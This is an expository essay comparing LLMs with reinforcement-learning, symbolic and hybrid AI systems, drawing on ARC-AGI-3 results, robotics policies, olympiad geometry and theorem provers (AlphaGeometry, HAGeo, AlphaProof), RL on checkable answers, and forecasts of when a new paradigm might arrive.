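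In one of the public games, for instance, the player must carry a symbol across a map to a matching object, transforming the symbol several times on the way to make it match. Every game has several levels. The first is a tutorial, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures such as keys and flowers. ARC Prize tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level on their first attempt. People typically spent seven or eight minutes on a game.

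A player's score depends on how few actions it needs. For each level, let $a$ be the number of actions the agent took and $h$ the number taken by a middling person among those who finished it. The level's score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

Squaring the ratio of human to agent actions heavily penalizes wasted actions. If a person needs 10 actions and the agent needs 100, the agent gets $0.1^2$, or 1%. The cap stops a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the total. The report's text gives the maximum level score as 115%, but the formula squares the cap as well, so a level can score up to about 132%. The game's score is an average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so in a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1 and level 5 has a weight of 5.

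Here is an invented agent that finishes four levels out of five:

| Level | Person's actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% | 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 25% | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 160 | 6.25% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0% | 5 | 0.00 |

The total is 2.5 out of a possible 15, so the agent scores 16.7% on the game. An agent that finished only these four levels could score at most 10/15, or 67%, however efficient it was. A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed to understand a game or understood it slowly.

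### The preview in 2025

ARC Prize ran a 30-day trial contest in the summer of 2025, before it had finished the test. It released three games and scored the entries on three others that it kept hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) lists the results, of which these are the main ones:

| Entry | Method | Score | Levels finished | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | Small network learning by trial and error | 12.58% | 18 | 255,964 |
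| Fluxonian | LLM with a special-purpose language | 8.04% | 5 | 11,890 |
| Blind Squirrel | Rules, a record of screens already seen, and a small network | 6.71% | 13 | 109,108 |
| Play Zero Agent | Random play and an LLM that watches video | 4.37% | 5 | 7,226 |
| Explore It Till You Solve It | Rules and a record of screens already seen | 3.64% | 12 | 278,158 |

StochasticGoose, from the company Tufa Labs, used a network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen, and it tried those actions more often. In one of the public games it made nearly 350 useless clicks before it learned which objects responded to clicking. This method wasted fewer moves and finished levels much faster than a random player would have, but it did not work out a game's goal or plan how to reach it.

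The LLM entries finished fewer levels but used far fewer actions per completed level. Fluxonian averaged about 2,400, compared with about 14,200 for StochasticGoose. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been too easy to solve by random search, a weakness that a persistent explorer would exploit.

### From below 1% to 100%

To make the full test harder to solve by luck, ARC Prize rejected any level that a random player would finish more than once in 10,000 tries. When it launched the test in March 2026, the best LLMs all scored below 1%: Claude Opus 4.6 got 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

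These scores aren't comparable with StochasticGoose's 12.58%, so the 25-fold gap doesn't mean that a small RL agent was 25 times better than the best LLMs. The preview used three hidden games, while the launch scores used 55 different and harder ones. The launch scoring also squared efficiency, which the preview's published method didn't mention, so an agent with a tenth of a person's efficiency on a level would have scored about 10% in the preview and 1% at launch. The preview does show that, on games suited to search, blind but well-directed trial and error could beat the LLM agents entered in 2025.

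In the spring, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.43% and 0.18%, and published its findings in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The models usually noticed what a key did but didn't work out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus saw that one key rotated a container and another dipped it in paint, but never realised that it should turn the container and then dip it to reproduce a target picture. The models also mistook the games for ones they knew. GPT-5.5, for example, treated the symbol-carrying game as Breakout. They could also finish a level while misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus solved the first level of one game in 37 actions while believing that clicking teleported its character, then carried that belief into the next level and never recovered.

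These look like deep failures of the kind that critics of LLMs had predicted, since the models relied on resemblance to their training data where they needed a causal model of something new. They lasted a few months. The ARC Prize results page gives the following best scores:

| Date in 2026 | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
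| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

By November, two other LLMs, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had also passed 97%, so the result doesn't depend on one company's training methods.

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the jump came from general improvement and how much from practice on similar games. The technical report describes how a developer could generate huge numbers of similar games to train on, and argues that something like this had already happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The designers tried to prevent it this time by making the hidden games unlike the public ones. That helps against copying particular games but not against training on unfamiliar games in general. If companies did train their models that way, the method would resemble XLand, which taught an agent to adapt by giving it a great variety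 of tasks, but it would start from a pretrained LLM instead of an untrained network.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, discards the model's private reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes in its reply. With the provider adapter, the model keeps its reasoning from move to move, and the software condenses the older parts when the record gets too long.

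OpenAI had started this argument in July, when it reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 scored three times as high once it could keep its reasoning and condense long records. With those settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first under the official harness. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without company-specific settings kept the comparison fair. By September, ARC Prize had decided to publish both scores.

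The gap is large for other models too. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these figures for three of them:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2%, the highest | Not given |

The standard harness is like asking a person to play while forgetting everything after each move except what they have written on a card. That is a reasonable test of note-taking, and ARC Prize believes a true AGI should pass it. But the people in its tests did not have to play that way, so the adapter gives the fairer comparison between LLMs and people. On the games solved with both setups, runs with the adapter also used 49% fewer tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. Even with the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% was twice the best score from July.

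The efficiency results may matter more than the total. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, with the adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected machines to remain less efficient than people even after they could finish the games, because it thought machines would need much more exploration. Instead, leading models generally played about as efficiently as people once they understood how a game worked.

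Efficiency in this sense counts only actions inside the game. It excludes money and the model's enormous training, which Chollet's definition of intelligence counts as prior experience. The 99.9% run cost about \$19,000 for 55 games, or roughly \$340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about \$13 per game they tried, plus \$5 for each one they finished. Such costs usually fall quickly, so the training is the more serious objection. The result still matters, because an RL agent trained from scratch also needs a vast amount of experience and has not matched it.

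GPT-6 Astra also invented symbols. In its notes it tracked each game in a compact code, with one line for the state of the machinery and another for a sequence of steps, such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". In that example it was planning changes to two parts, 8 and 10, which it had labelled by their colours. It wrote game rules as logical statements. When ARC Prize let it run programs, it wrote separate ones to find routes, handle fights and predict where the guards would walk in a maze game, and checked their predictions against what it saw.

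Supporters of symbolic AI have long argued that a general system needs explicit rules and variables. The very capable system here uses them, but a neural network, not a person, selected the symbols needed for a new game. This supports the claim that symbols are useful for reasoning about something new, but weakens the claim that people must build them in. Jiayuan Mao also hoped for a system that makes up its own symbols, though by a route that started from the symbolic side.

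### The contest for open systems

ARC Prize's own contest allows no internet access, limits computing power and requires entrants to publish their code. The big companies' models run on remote computers, so they can't enter. One might expect these conditions to favour small specialised agents like StochasticGoose.

At the end of June, ARC Prize awarded its first prizes of 2026 to the three best entries, all built on open LLMs of roughly 30 billion parameters. Tufa Labs, the company behind StochasticGoose, won after replacing that system's trial-and-error network with an LLM that plays by writing and running short programs. The team found that the model did worse with hand-made tools than when it improvised. The second-placed entry kept some hand-written rules for where to click when the model produced no better move. The third included extra components for proposing and comparing moves, but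 they were all switched off in its best run.

Results for the whole year came out on December 4. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, and that the \$700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%, went unclaimed. Another highly ranked system illustrates the field's move away from learned exploration. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an open LLM on a single graphics card. The agent tries a few moves to test an idea about the rules, then records in files which ideas it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It has no learned exploration policy, which StochasticGoose mainly relied on, and it trains no weights on the test games. However, one of the entries that Frieder selected used an LLM previously trained with RL.

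Systems without language pretraining still compete. On the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, a network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch scored 35.69% in the 2026 contest, though the winner scored 91.25%. Someone may yet build a small agent that does well on ARC-AGI-3 too. But LLMs have closed off what may once have looked like the best opportunity for RL agents and program search, a test on which remembered training data doesn't help.

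Passing the test doesn't amount to general intelligence, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that GPT-6 has it. The test's games are short and deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and each has a fixed goal that the player can find. NetHack is random, a winning game lasts tens of thousands of turns or more, and a single mistake can end it. The LLMs tested on it so far do badly. ARC Prize is preparing a fourth test for early 2027, which is meant to test the ability to invent new ideas rather than work out existing rules.

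### Robots

The case for purpose-trained policies is stronger in robotics, because a robot has to react quickly and text contains little about how to balance or grip. In 2023 Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich that learned by RL mostly in a simulator, won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It adjusted its controls 100 times a second, so an LLM that takes a second to answer couldn't fly it.

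Pretraining on images and text from the web can help robots handle objects, because much of the difficulty lies in recognising things and understanding what someone wants. In 2023, Google DeepMind compared a robot policy that had this pretraining, RT-2, with an earlier one, RT-1. RT-1 had learned from about 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered robots through kitchen tasks. RT-2 started from a pretrained model, then learned from the same kind of demonstrations to output the robot's movements as text. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks. With objects, backgrounds and rooms that the robots hadn't seen, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%.

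Pretraining therefore roughly doubled RT-2's success in new situations, but it didn't teach the robot any movement that was missing from the demonstrations. The largest version could also issue only one to three commands a second. Robot builders have since largely adopted pretraining. Physical Intelligence's π0 (2024) and Google's Gemini Robotics (2025) both began as models pretrained on images and text, with faster parts added to produce the movements. For handling objects, purpose-trained policies and language models have mostly merged into single systems. RL remains the usual method for walking and flying, where engineers have good simulators and clear goals.

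These robot results are one to four years old, and LLMs have since become much better at learning unfamiliar controls, as ARC-AGI-3 shows. An early Google experiment suggests that better LLMs could help robots plan. In 2022 its SayCan system combined an LLM's choice among skills that a robot had already learned, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can, with a separate estimate of whether each skill would work at that moment. In a mock kitchen the system chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of requests and completed 74%. Bad plans caused more of its failures than clumsy movements did, even though the robot had only one arm.

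## Hybrid systems and which part does the work

Many of AI's best results come from hybrid systems such as SayCan, but a high score for the whole system doesn't show which part is responsible. Researchers can find out by removing a part, or replacing it with something cruder, and measuring how far the score falls. They have done this most thoroughly in school geometry, where the conclusion about which part mattered changed after researchers improved the remaining parts.

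### AlphaGeometry

In *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems in plane geometry. They tested it on 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

AlphaGeometry joins a neural network to a symbolic engine. The engine applies fixed rules to the known facts about a figure, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats until nothing new follows. It also writes relations between angles and between lengths as linear equations and solves them, so it can combine many small equalities at once. But it can't add anything to the figure, and many olympiad problems need a point that isn't in the problem statement. The network proposes these points.

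Suppose the task is to show that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, and the engine is stuck. The network proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD then have the same three side lengths, because AB = AC, BD = DC and they share the side AD. Triangles with the same three side lengths have the same angles, so the engine can conclude that the angles at B and C are equal. On harder problems, the network and the engine take turns until the engine reaches the conclusion or time runs out.

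Very few human geometry proofs exist in a form that a computer can read, so the team generated its own. It ran the engine on nearly a billion random figures and traced which points the engine used to prove each fact it derived. Some proofs need a point that the fact itself doesn't mention, just as the statement about the angles at B and C doesn't mention D. The team marked such points as constructions for the network to learn. This produced about 100 million theorems, some 9 million of which needed a construction.

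AlphaGeometry's neural network has the same basic design as an LLM and learns by predicting the next symbol, but no person wrote any of its training text. The system therefore doesn't depend on pretraining on human language and counts as non-LLM AI.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 0 |
| Engine with geometric rules only | 7 |
| Engine with rules and equations | 14 |
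| The same engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | 15 |
| The same engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The average gold medallist would have solved about 26 problems. The engine solved 11 more problems with the trained network than it did alone, but only one more with GPT-4, despite GPT-4's general knowledge. On this evidence, the specialised network deserved much of the credit.

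### The same problems without the network

Wu's method, which Wu Wen-Tsün published in the 1970s, translates geometry problems into algebra. For example, algebra can prove that the midpoint of the longest side of a right-angled triangle is equally far from all three corners. If the right angle is at $(0,0)$ and the other corners are at $(2a,0)$ and $(0,2b)$, the midpoint is $(a,b)$, and its squared distance to every corner is $a^2+b^2$. Wu's method does this kind of calculation automatically with much more complicated polynomials.

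Trinh and colleagues had reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) solved 15 with it, 14 of them within five seconds each on a laptop. Running it alongside AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine solved 21, a little below the average silver medallist's 22.9. Wu's method also solved two problems that AlphaGeometry had not, so Wu's method and AlphaGeometry together solved 27.

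*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) then presented HAGeo, a program that uses no neural network. HAGeo draws the figure with actual coordinates and looks for coincidences. For instance, if the midpoint of a segment happens to lie on a circle already in the figure, the midpoint is probably useful, and HAGeo may add it. It adds points in six rounds and then runs the engine. If that fails, it starts again with a different selection, up to 4,096 times.

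HAGeo solved 28 of the 30 problems. Adding points at random solved 25, as many as Trinh and colleagues had reported for AlphaGeometry. Duan and colleagues credit AlphaGeometry with 24 because they found a mistake in one of its proofs. Random points probably did so much better than the hand-written rules of 2024 because the new engine was faster. It took 1.75 seconds per problem on average, compared with 42.77 for AlphaGeometry's, so it could test far more figures in the same time.

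So a removal test compares a part only with whatever replaces it. AlphaGeometry solved 11 more problems when its network added points than when no points were added, but it solved no more than a system that added random points and checked them with a faster engine.

Thirty problems is a small test, and most are fairly easy by olympiad standards. On a new set of 409 problems that are harder on average, HAGeo solved 64%, random points 50% and AlphaGeometry 43%, with roughly equal numbers of attempts. The comparison somewhat disadvantages AlphaGeometry, because the team had to make its search 32 times narrower to fit it into 90 minutes on one machine. None of the methods did well on the 22 hardest problems. HAGeo solved two with four times as many attempts, and AlphaGeometry solved none.

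DeepMind improved both parts of its own system. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that it solved 42 of 50 IMO problems from 2000 to 2024, while its engine alone solved 16. They also ran several tests that bear on the question of credit:

- They trained one network from scratch on geometry and gave another of the same size, 3.3 billion parameters, a start on mathematical text. Both solved equally many problems, though they proposed slightly different points and worked better together.
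- They translated the training data from its special notation into English. This made no difference either.
- They had the networks write whole proofs without the engine. Most of the individual steps were sound, but the networks couldn't complete a proof.

The clearest evidence for symbolic AI comes from geometry, where the symbolic engine was essential, the neural network was useful but replaceable, and pretraining on human text added little.

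The result is limited because people or LLMs still have to translate each problem into the engine's notation. Gemini successfully translated 33 of 44 problems, and HAGeo's team had to correct most of GPT-4o's translations by hand. The notation also can't express some problems, such as those about inequalities or an unspecified number of points.

LLMs have since solved olympiad problems without a symbolic engine. According to *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), an experimental OpenAI model and Google's Gemini Deep Think both reached gold-medal level at the 2025 IMO, writing their proofs in ordinary language. Both earned full marks on five of the six problems, including the geometry problem. Less than two years earlier, GPT-4 without an engine had solved none of the 30 geometry problems used to test AlphaGeometry.

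### AlphaProof

Geometry is unusual in that a small set of rules generates most of the facts worth knowing. For algebra and number theory, DeepMind built AlphaProof, which Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*. Its combination of a neural network and tree search comes from AlphaZero, but instead of playing games it proves statements in the proof-checking language Lean.

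At each point in a proof, Lean displays the known facts and the remaining goals. AlphaProof's network, which has 3 billion parameters, suggests several next steps and estimates how many more the proof needs. The search tries the steps in Lean, discards invalid ones and concentrates on the promising branches. Each step loses one point, so shorter proofs score higher. If a step splits the goal into two parts, one needing three more steps and the other five, AlphaProof counts only the longer part and treats the position as five steps from the end. This encourages the network to split a problem into parts of similar difficulty.

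The network learned in stages:

1. It learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text.
2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean.
3. A version of Gemini translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, several for each problem.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, and the network learned from every success.

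A mistranslated problem was still useful for practice, since AlphaProof could try to disprove it. The software that assigned the problems favoured those that AlphaProof solved only some of the time. Practising on the problems took about 80,000 TPU days, equivalent to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips running for 20 days. Translating them took about 100,000 TPU days.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof also trained on variants of it, such as special cases and generalisations. On a set of past IMO problems without geometry, it solved 43.7% with 12 TPU hours of search per problem, and 58.3% after 500 TPU days of training on variants. At the 2024 IMO it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of training on each. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, which brought the total to 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People had translated the problems into Lean,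 and Gemini had suggested hundreds of possible answers for the problems that required one. AlphaProof refuted most of the wrong answers quickly.

AlphaProof clearly learned from experience in its practice stage, but it relied much more on human data than AlphaZero did. A game of chess always starts from the same position, and a player who moves at random will still reach the end and learn who won. AlphaProof needed a million human problems as starting positions. Its moves are pieces of text, and random text is almost never a valid step in Lean. Hubert and colleagues call the pretraining an essential foundation, because the human proofs in Lean amounted to only about 5 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the pretraining text. That seems right, but it is a judgement about the design, and settling it would require training the same network without pretraining, which would take tens of thousands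 of TPU days.

### Reinforcement on checkable answers

LLM developers now use a simpler form of the same idea, without the tree search. Suppose the problem is to count the positive divisors of 360.

1. The pretrained model writes several attempts, say eight. They differ because the model draws each piece of text at random according to its probabilities.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, 24, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. It doesn't look at the reasoning.
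3. If two attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct attempt is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong one is 0.25 below it.
4. Training adjusts the parameters to make the above-average attempts more probable and the others less so.
5. The process repeats with a great many other problems.

In symbols, a basic version changes the parameters $\theta$ in the direction

$$\sum_{i=1}^{8}(r_i-\bar r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

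where $x$ is the problem, $y_i$ an attempt, $r_i$ its reward, $\bar r$ the average reward and $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ the probability that the model writes that attempt.

If all eight attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. A network with random parameters, choosing among 50,000 pieces of text, would write a given solution 20 pieces long about once in $10^{94}$ attempts. This calculation is a kind of removal test for the model's earlier training, and it explains why nobody trains a general reasoner this way from scratch.

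Human examples of reasoning are easier to remove. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without first showing it any long worked solutions. The model's score on a US school mathematics contest rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and it started writing longer solutions and rechecking its work.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates new ability or makes existing ability more reliable. Later in 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared models before and after training, giving both many attempts at each problem. A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ per attempt solves it at least once in $k$ attempts with probability

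$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose the original model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time, while the trained model solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model does far better. With 200 attempts at each, the original model does better, because it almost certainly solves A and has a 98% chance of solving B. Yue and colleagues found this pattern in several families of models, with the trained models ahead after a few attempts and the originals ahead after many. This suggests that training made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve after pretraining, but slightly narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

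The same year, Rulin Shao and colleagues found that rewarding one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random raised its score on a standard mathematics test by about 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so most of the gain must have come from abilities the model already had. But random rewards often failed to help other families of models.

The evidence for new ability comes mainly from longer and more varied training. A team at NVIDIA trained a small model for much longer than usual on many kinds of puzzle, and it solved some that the original model failed however many attempts it had. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained a small LLM, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 simple games. The trained model then answered 63% of a separate set of reasoning problems correctly, more than the original model or versions trained on mathematics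 or code. Since those problems weren't games, the model must have acquired or strengthened something fairly general. We can't tell whether that ability was new or only strengthened, because the original model wasn't given hundreds of attempts.

The distinction between sharpening existing abilities and adding new ones matters less as tasks get longer. A model that gets each step of a 50-step proof right half the time completes the proof about once in a quadrillion attempts. Sharpening its reliability to 98% per step gives it a better than one-in-three chance, so for practical purposes it can now do something it couldn't do before. The tests by Yue's team used problems with short solutions, so they provide little evidence about the long proofs that LLMs produced in 2026. But pretraining still had to supply the steps, or something close to them.

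### Programs, planners and maps

LLMs also use symbols while they work. Vaishak Belle argues in *Beyond Large Language Models* that a model that can run code can calculate a result instead of guessing it, and that this separates tasks suited to pattern-matching from those that need exact computation. He admits that competition mathematics is a convenient case because it has clear rules and checkable solutions.

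In SCALAR, a hybrid system that learned to play the game Craftax, an LLM describes skills, a symbolic planner puts them in order and RL trains each one. The LLM first guessed that a player needs 19 pieces of wood, 11 of stone and 3 of iron before going for a diamond, when 9, 5 and 1 are enough. When Zabounidis and colleagues stopped the LLM from using successful attempts to correct such mistakes, the success rate at collecting diamonds fell from 88.2% to 67.3%. At growing and eating a plant, it fell from about 91% to zero. The plant takes about 600 steps to ripen, and the game's manual doesn't mention that the player has to sleep, eat and drink in the meantime.

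Plain RL, which had neither an LLM nor a planner, collected diamonds at most 46.9% of the time. But it did better than SCALAR at the easier goal of entering the dungeon, succeeding in 77% to 97% of attempts, depending on the algorithm, compared with 58% for SCALAR. SCALAR had trained only the skills on the direct route and never learned to fight properly.

The team also changed the game's recipes after training. When an iron pickaxe needed two pieces of iron instead of one, SCALAR's success at collecting diamonds dropped to 5.4%, no better than plain RL. Once the LLM had examined new attempts and revised its description, the rate returned to 86.1%. The LLM's knowledge was therefore a good starting point, but it had to be corrected through experience. These experiments don't show whether the LLM was necessary, since a programmer could have written the skills.

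Creus Castanyer and colleagues kept the LLM the same and varied how the game was presented to it. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, played the full version of Craftax without any training in the game. It earned 0.3% of the maximum reward when it read the game's own text descriptions, 3.7% when it saw pictures, and 11.4% when it saw a map made of characters with a key to explain them. Each figure is an average of only five games, but the gap is very large for a change that involved no training. Using a stronger LLM also made a big difference. In a single trial with the character map and the most reasoning time, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4%, compared with an average of 15.8% for Sol under the same conditions.

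### The dispute over credit

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of purely neural AI, argued in a 2025 essay on OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 that LLMs that use tools vindicate neurosymbolic systems. An LLM that writes a Python program and reads the result combines a neural network with a symbolic system. If it does better than the same LLM without Python, some of its performance comes from the symbolic part.

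The usual reply is that Python had existed for decades without solving these problems, and the new element was the model writing the programs. A commenter on Marcus's essay who had worked with Douglas Lenat on Cyc argued similarly that helping with coding and counting letters doesn't explain symbolic AI's half century of hype and failure. Another commenter thought the dispute was badly framed, since a neural network is itself a set of fixed arithmetic rules. On this view, the question is whether a system can learn its rules from data or needs some of them in advance.

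Removal tests can help to show whether hybrid systems need rules supplied in advance. In *How Large Language Models Need Symbolism*, Deng and Li (2025) argue that they do, at least where data is scarce. They say that good notation compresses human insight, as Leibniz's $dy/dx$ makes the chain rule look like cancelling fractions, and that AlphaGeometry succeeded because its network learned a symbolic language that people had designed. Chervonyi and colleagues' translation test counts against this explanation of AlphaGeometry's success, since training in English worked just as well. But people also designed the engine's rules, which generated all the training data. Deng and Li have better evidence in LegoNE, a system in which an LLM guided by a symbolic compiler designed an algorithm for a game theory problem that beat all earlier ones by human experts.

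| Part removed or replaced | Score with it | Score without it | What the test favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry's network, leaving the bare engine | 25 of 30 | 14 of 30 | Neural network |
| The same network, replaced by HAGeo's search and a faster engine | 25 of 30 | 28 of 30 | Symbols |
| Mathematical pretraining of a network in AlphaGeometry2 | Same | Same | Neither; language pretraining is unnecessary here |
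| The engine in AlphaGeometry2 | 42 of 50 | No complete proofs | Symbols |
| SCALAR's corrections from experience | 88.2% | 67.3% | Learning from experience |
| SCALAR's LLM and planner, leaving plain RL | 88.2% | 46.9% at best | The combination |
| The character map for GPT-5.6 Sol, replaced by the game's own text | 11.4% | 0.3% | Symbols |

Symbols help most in tests from domains where people had already found a compact vocabulary. Hand-written skills similarly raised LLMs' average NetHack score almost fourfold. But on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs found that its LLM did worse with hand-made tools than with programs it improvised, and GPT-6 Astra invented its own notation.

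Geometry provides the best evidence so far that other systems could replace LLMs, because HAGeo reaches gold-medal level with no neural network. But hybrids built for tasks further from geometry have relied more on language pretraining. AlphaProof used it twice, in its own network and in the model that translated its problems. SCALAR needed an LLM to read a manual. Someone may yet train a general theorem prover from scratch, which would test that claim much better than another geometry program would.

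The combination claim holds up well, but it may support further work on symbolic AI less than its supporters hoped. AlexNot's program search may have helped a neural solver on ARC-AGI-2. Lean and Python make LLMs more reliable, and programs that check answers supply the reward for much of their training. However, Lean and Python are general-purpose tools that people built for other reasons. If an LLM can write whatever rules a problem needs and run them in Python, combining neural networks with symbols may not require much more work on symbolic AI itself.

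## How long a new approach would take to arrive and catch up

Many people who expect general intelligence from something other than LLMs are waiting for an idea that nobody has had yet, such as a way for an agent to invent useful abstractions and plan with them. No experiment can measure how long such an idea will take to arrive, so forecasters have to rely on indirect evidence, mainly how often big ideas have arrived in the past and how much computation the human brain seems to need.

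### The time since the last breakthrough

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander disputes an argument LLM sceptics often make, that general intelligence is far away because it needs a new paradigm. He accepts for the sake of argument that a new paradigm is needed, but not that it must therefore be far away. His landmarks in the development of today's LLMs are neural networks in the 1950s, multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer (the network design that LLMs use) in 2017, chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022, and models that reason at length in 2024. He applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so by this rule the next advance of that size should be about nine years away.

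The rule depends on one assumption, that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between the last breakthrough and the next. There is then a one-in-four chance that today falls in the final quarter of the gap, and in that case the years left are at most a third of the years already gone. That is three years for the transformer and a little over five for deep learning, which matches Alexander's figures. In general, after $s$ years without a breakthrough, the chance of one within the next $t$ years is

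$$P=\frac{t}{s+t}.$$

| A breakthrough as big as | Years since | Within 5 years | Within 10 | Within 20 | Within 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models that reason at length (2024) | 2 | 71% | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 36% | 53% | 69% | 77% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 24% | 38% | 56% | 65% |
| Multi-layer networks (1967) | 59 | 8% | 14% | 25% | 34% |

Alexander uses only the two middle rows. He places Yann LeCun, who wants to keep deep learning but not LLMs, in the same row as the transformer. A purely symbolic route to general intelligence would use no neural networks, which puts it in the bottom row at best.

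The ten-year chance in the table runs from 14% to 83%, depending on what counts as a breakthrough, and nobody knows in advance how big the missing idea is. The list covers ideas that led to LLMs, so it leaves out AlphaGo's self-play and all of program search. It also leaves out ideas whose importance nobody has noticed yet. The transformer's inventors presented it as a better way to translate languages, and a comparable idea from 2023 might look just as modest today.

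Past cases test the rule only weakly. In 1976, nine years after multi-layer networks, it would have given a 53% chance of the next landmark by 1986. On Alexander's list, that landmark came in 2010, and the rule would have given about a one-in-five chance of a wait that long. The long wait doesn't refute the rule, but the forecast would have badly misled anyone who planned around it.

The rule also learns from a single event. Suppose instead that breakthroughs arrive at a constant but unknown rate, with no order of magnitude for that rate more likely than another beforehand. After $k$ breakthroughs in the last $S$ years, the chance of another within $t$ years is then

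$$P=1-\left(\frac{S}{S+t}\right)^{k}.$$

With $k=1$ this is Alexander's rule. Counting both deep learning and the transformer gives a 62% chance within ten years. Also counting the networks of 1967, which brings in the long gap after them, lowers the chance to 37%. Either choice seems defensible.

Alexander thinks progress will be faster than his rule predicts, because the number of researchers has grown enormously and AI systems will soon add to it. Ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out, but he points out that growing fields have tended to compensate by adding people. This argument is reasonable for AI as a whole but less convincing for approaches that most of those researchers aren't working on.

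His essay also contains an argument on the other side. Alexander expects the leading laboratories to ignore new paradigms for as long as LLMs keep improving with more computing power. When that stops, he thinks they will spend a few months trying proposals they already have, and that one of them will work. If he is right about the laboratories ignoring new paradigms, a new approach is unlikely to get serious backing in the next three to five years unless LLMs stall. His prediction that one of the proposals will work assumes that the laboratories already have a good one.

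### From a new idea to general ability

The transformer was introduced in 2017 and ChatGPT in 2022, and in late 2026 LLMs still fall short of the demanding standard for general intelligence. So even in the best case anyone can point to, general ability arrives at least nine years after the idea. Alexander replies that laboratories spent most of the first five years scaling up, and that they could now give a promising design enough computing power for a brain-sized model almost at once.

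A delay of $L$ years is easy to add to the rule, by replacing $t$ with $t-L$. For a breakthrough of the transformer's size:

| Delay before general ability | Within 10 years | Within 20 | Within 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 69% | 77% |
| 5 years | 36% | 63% | 74% |
| 9 years | 10% | 55% | 70% |

The delay matters a great deal for the next ten years and rather little for the next thirty.

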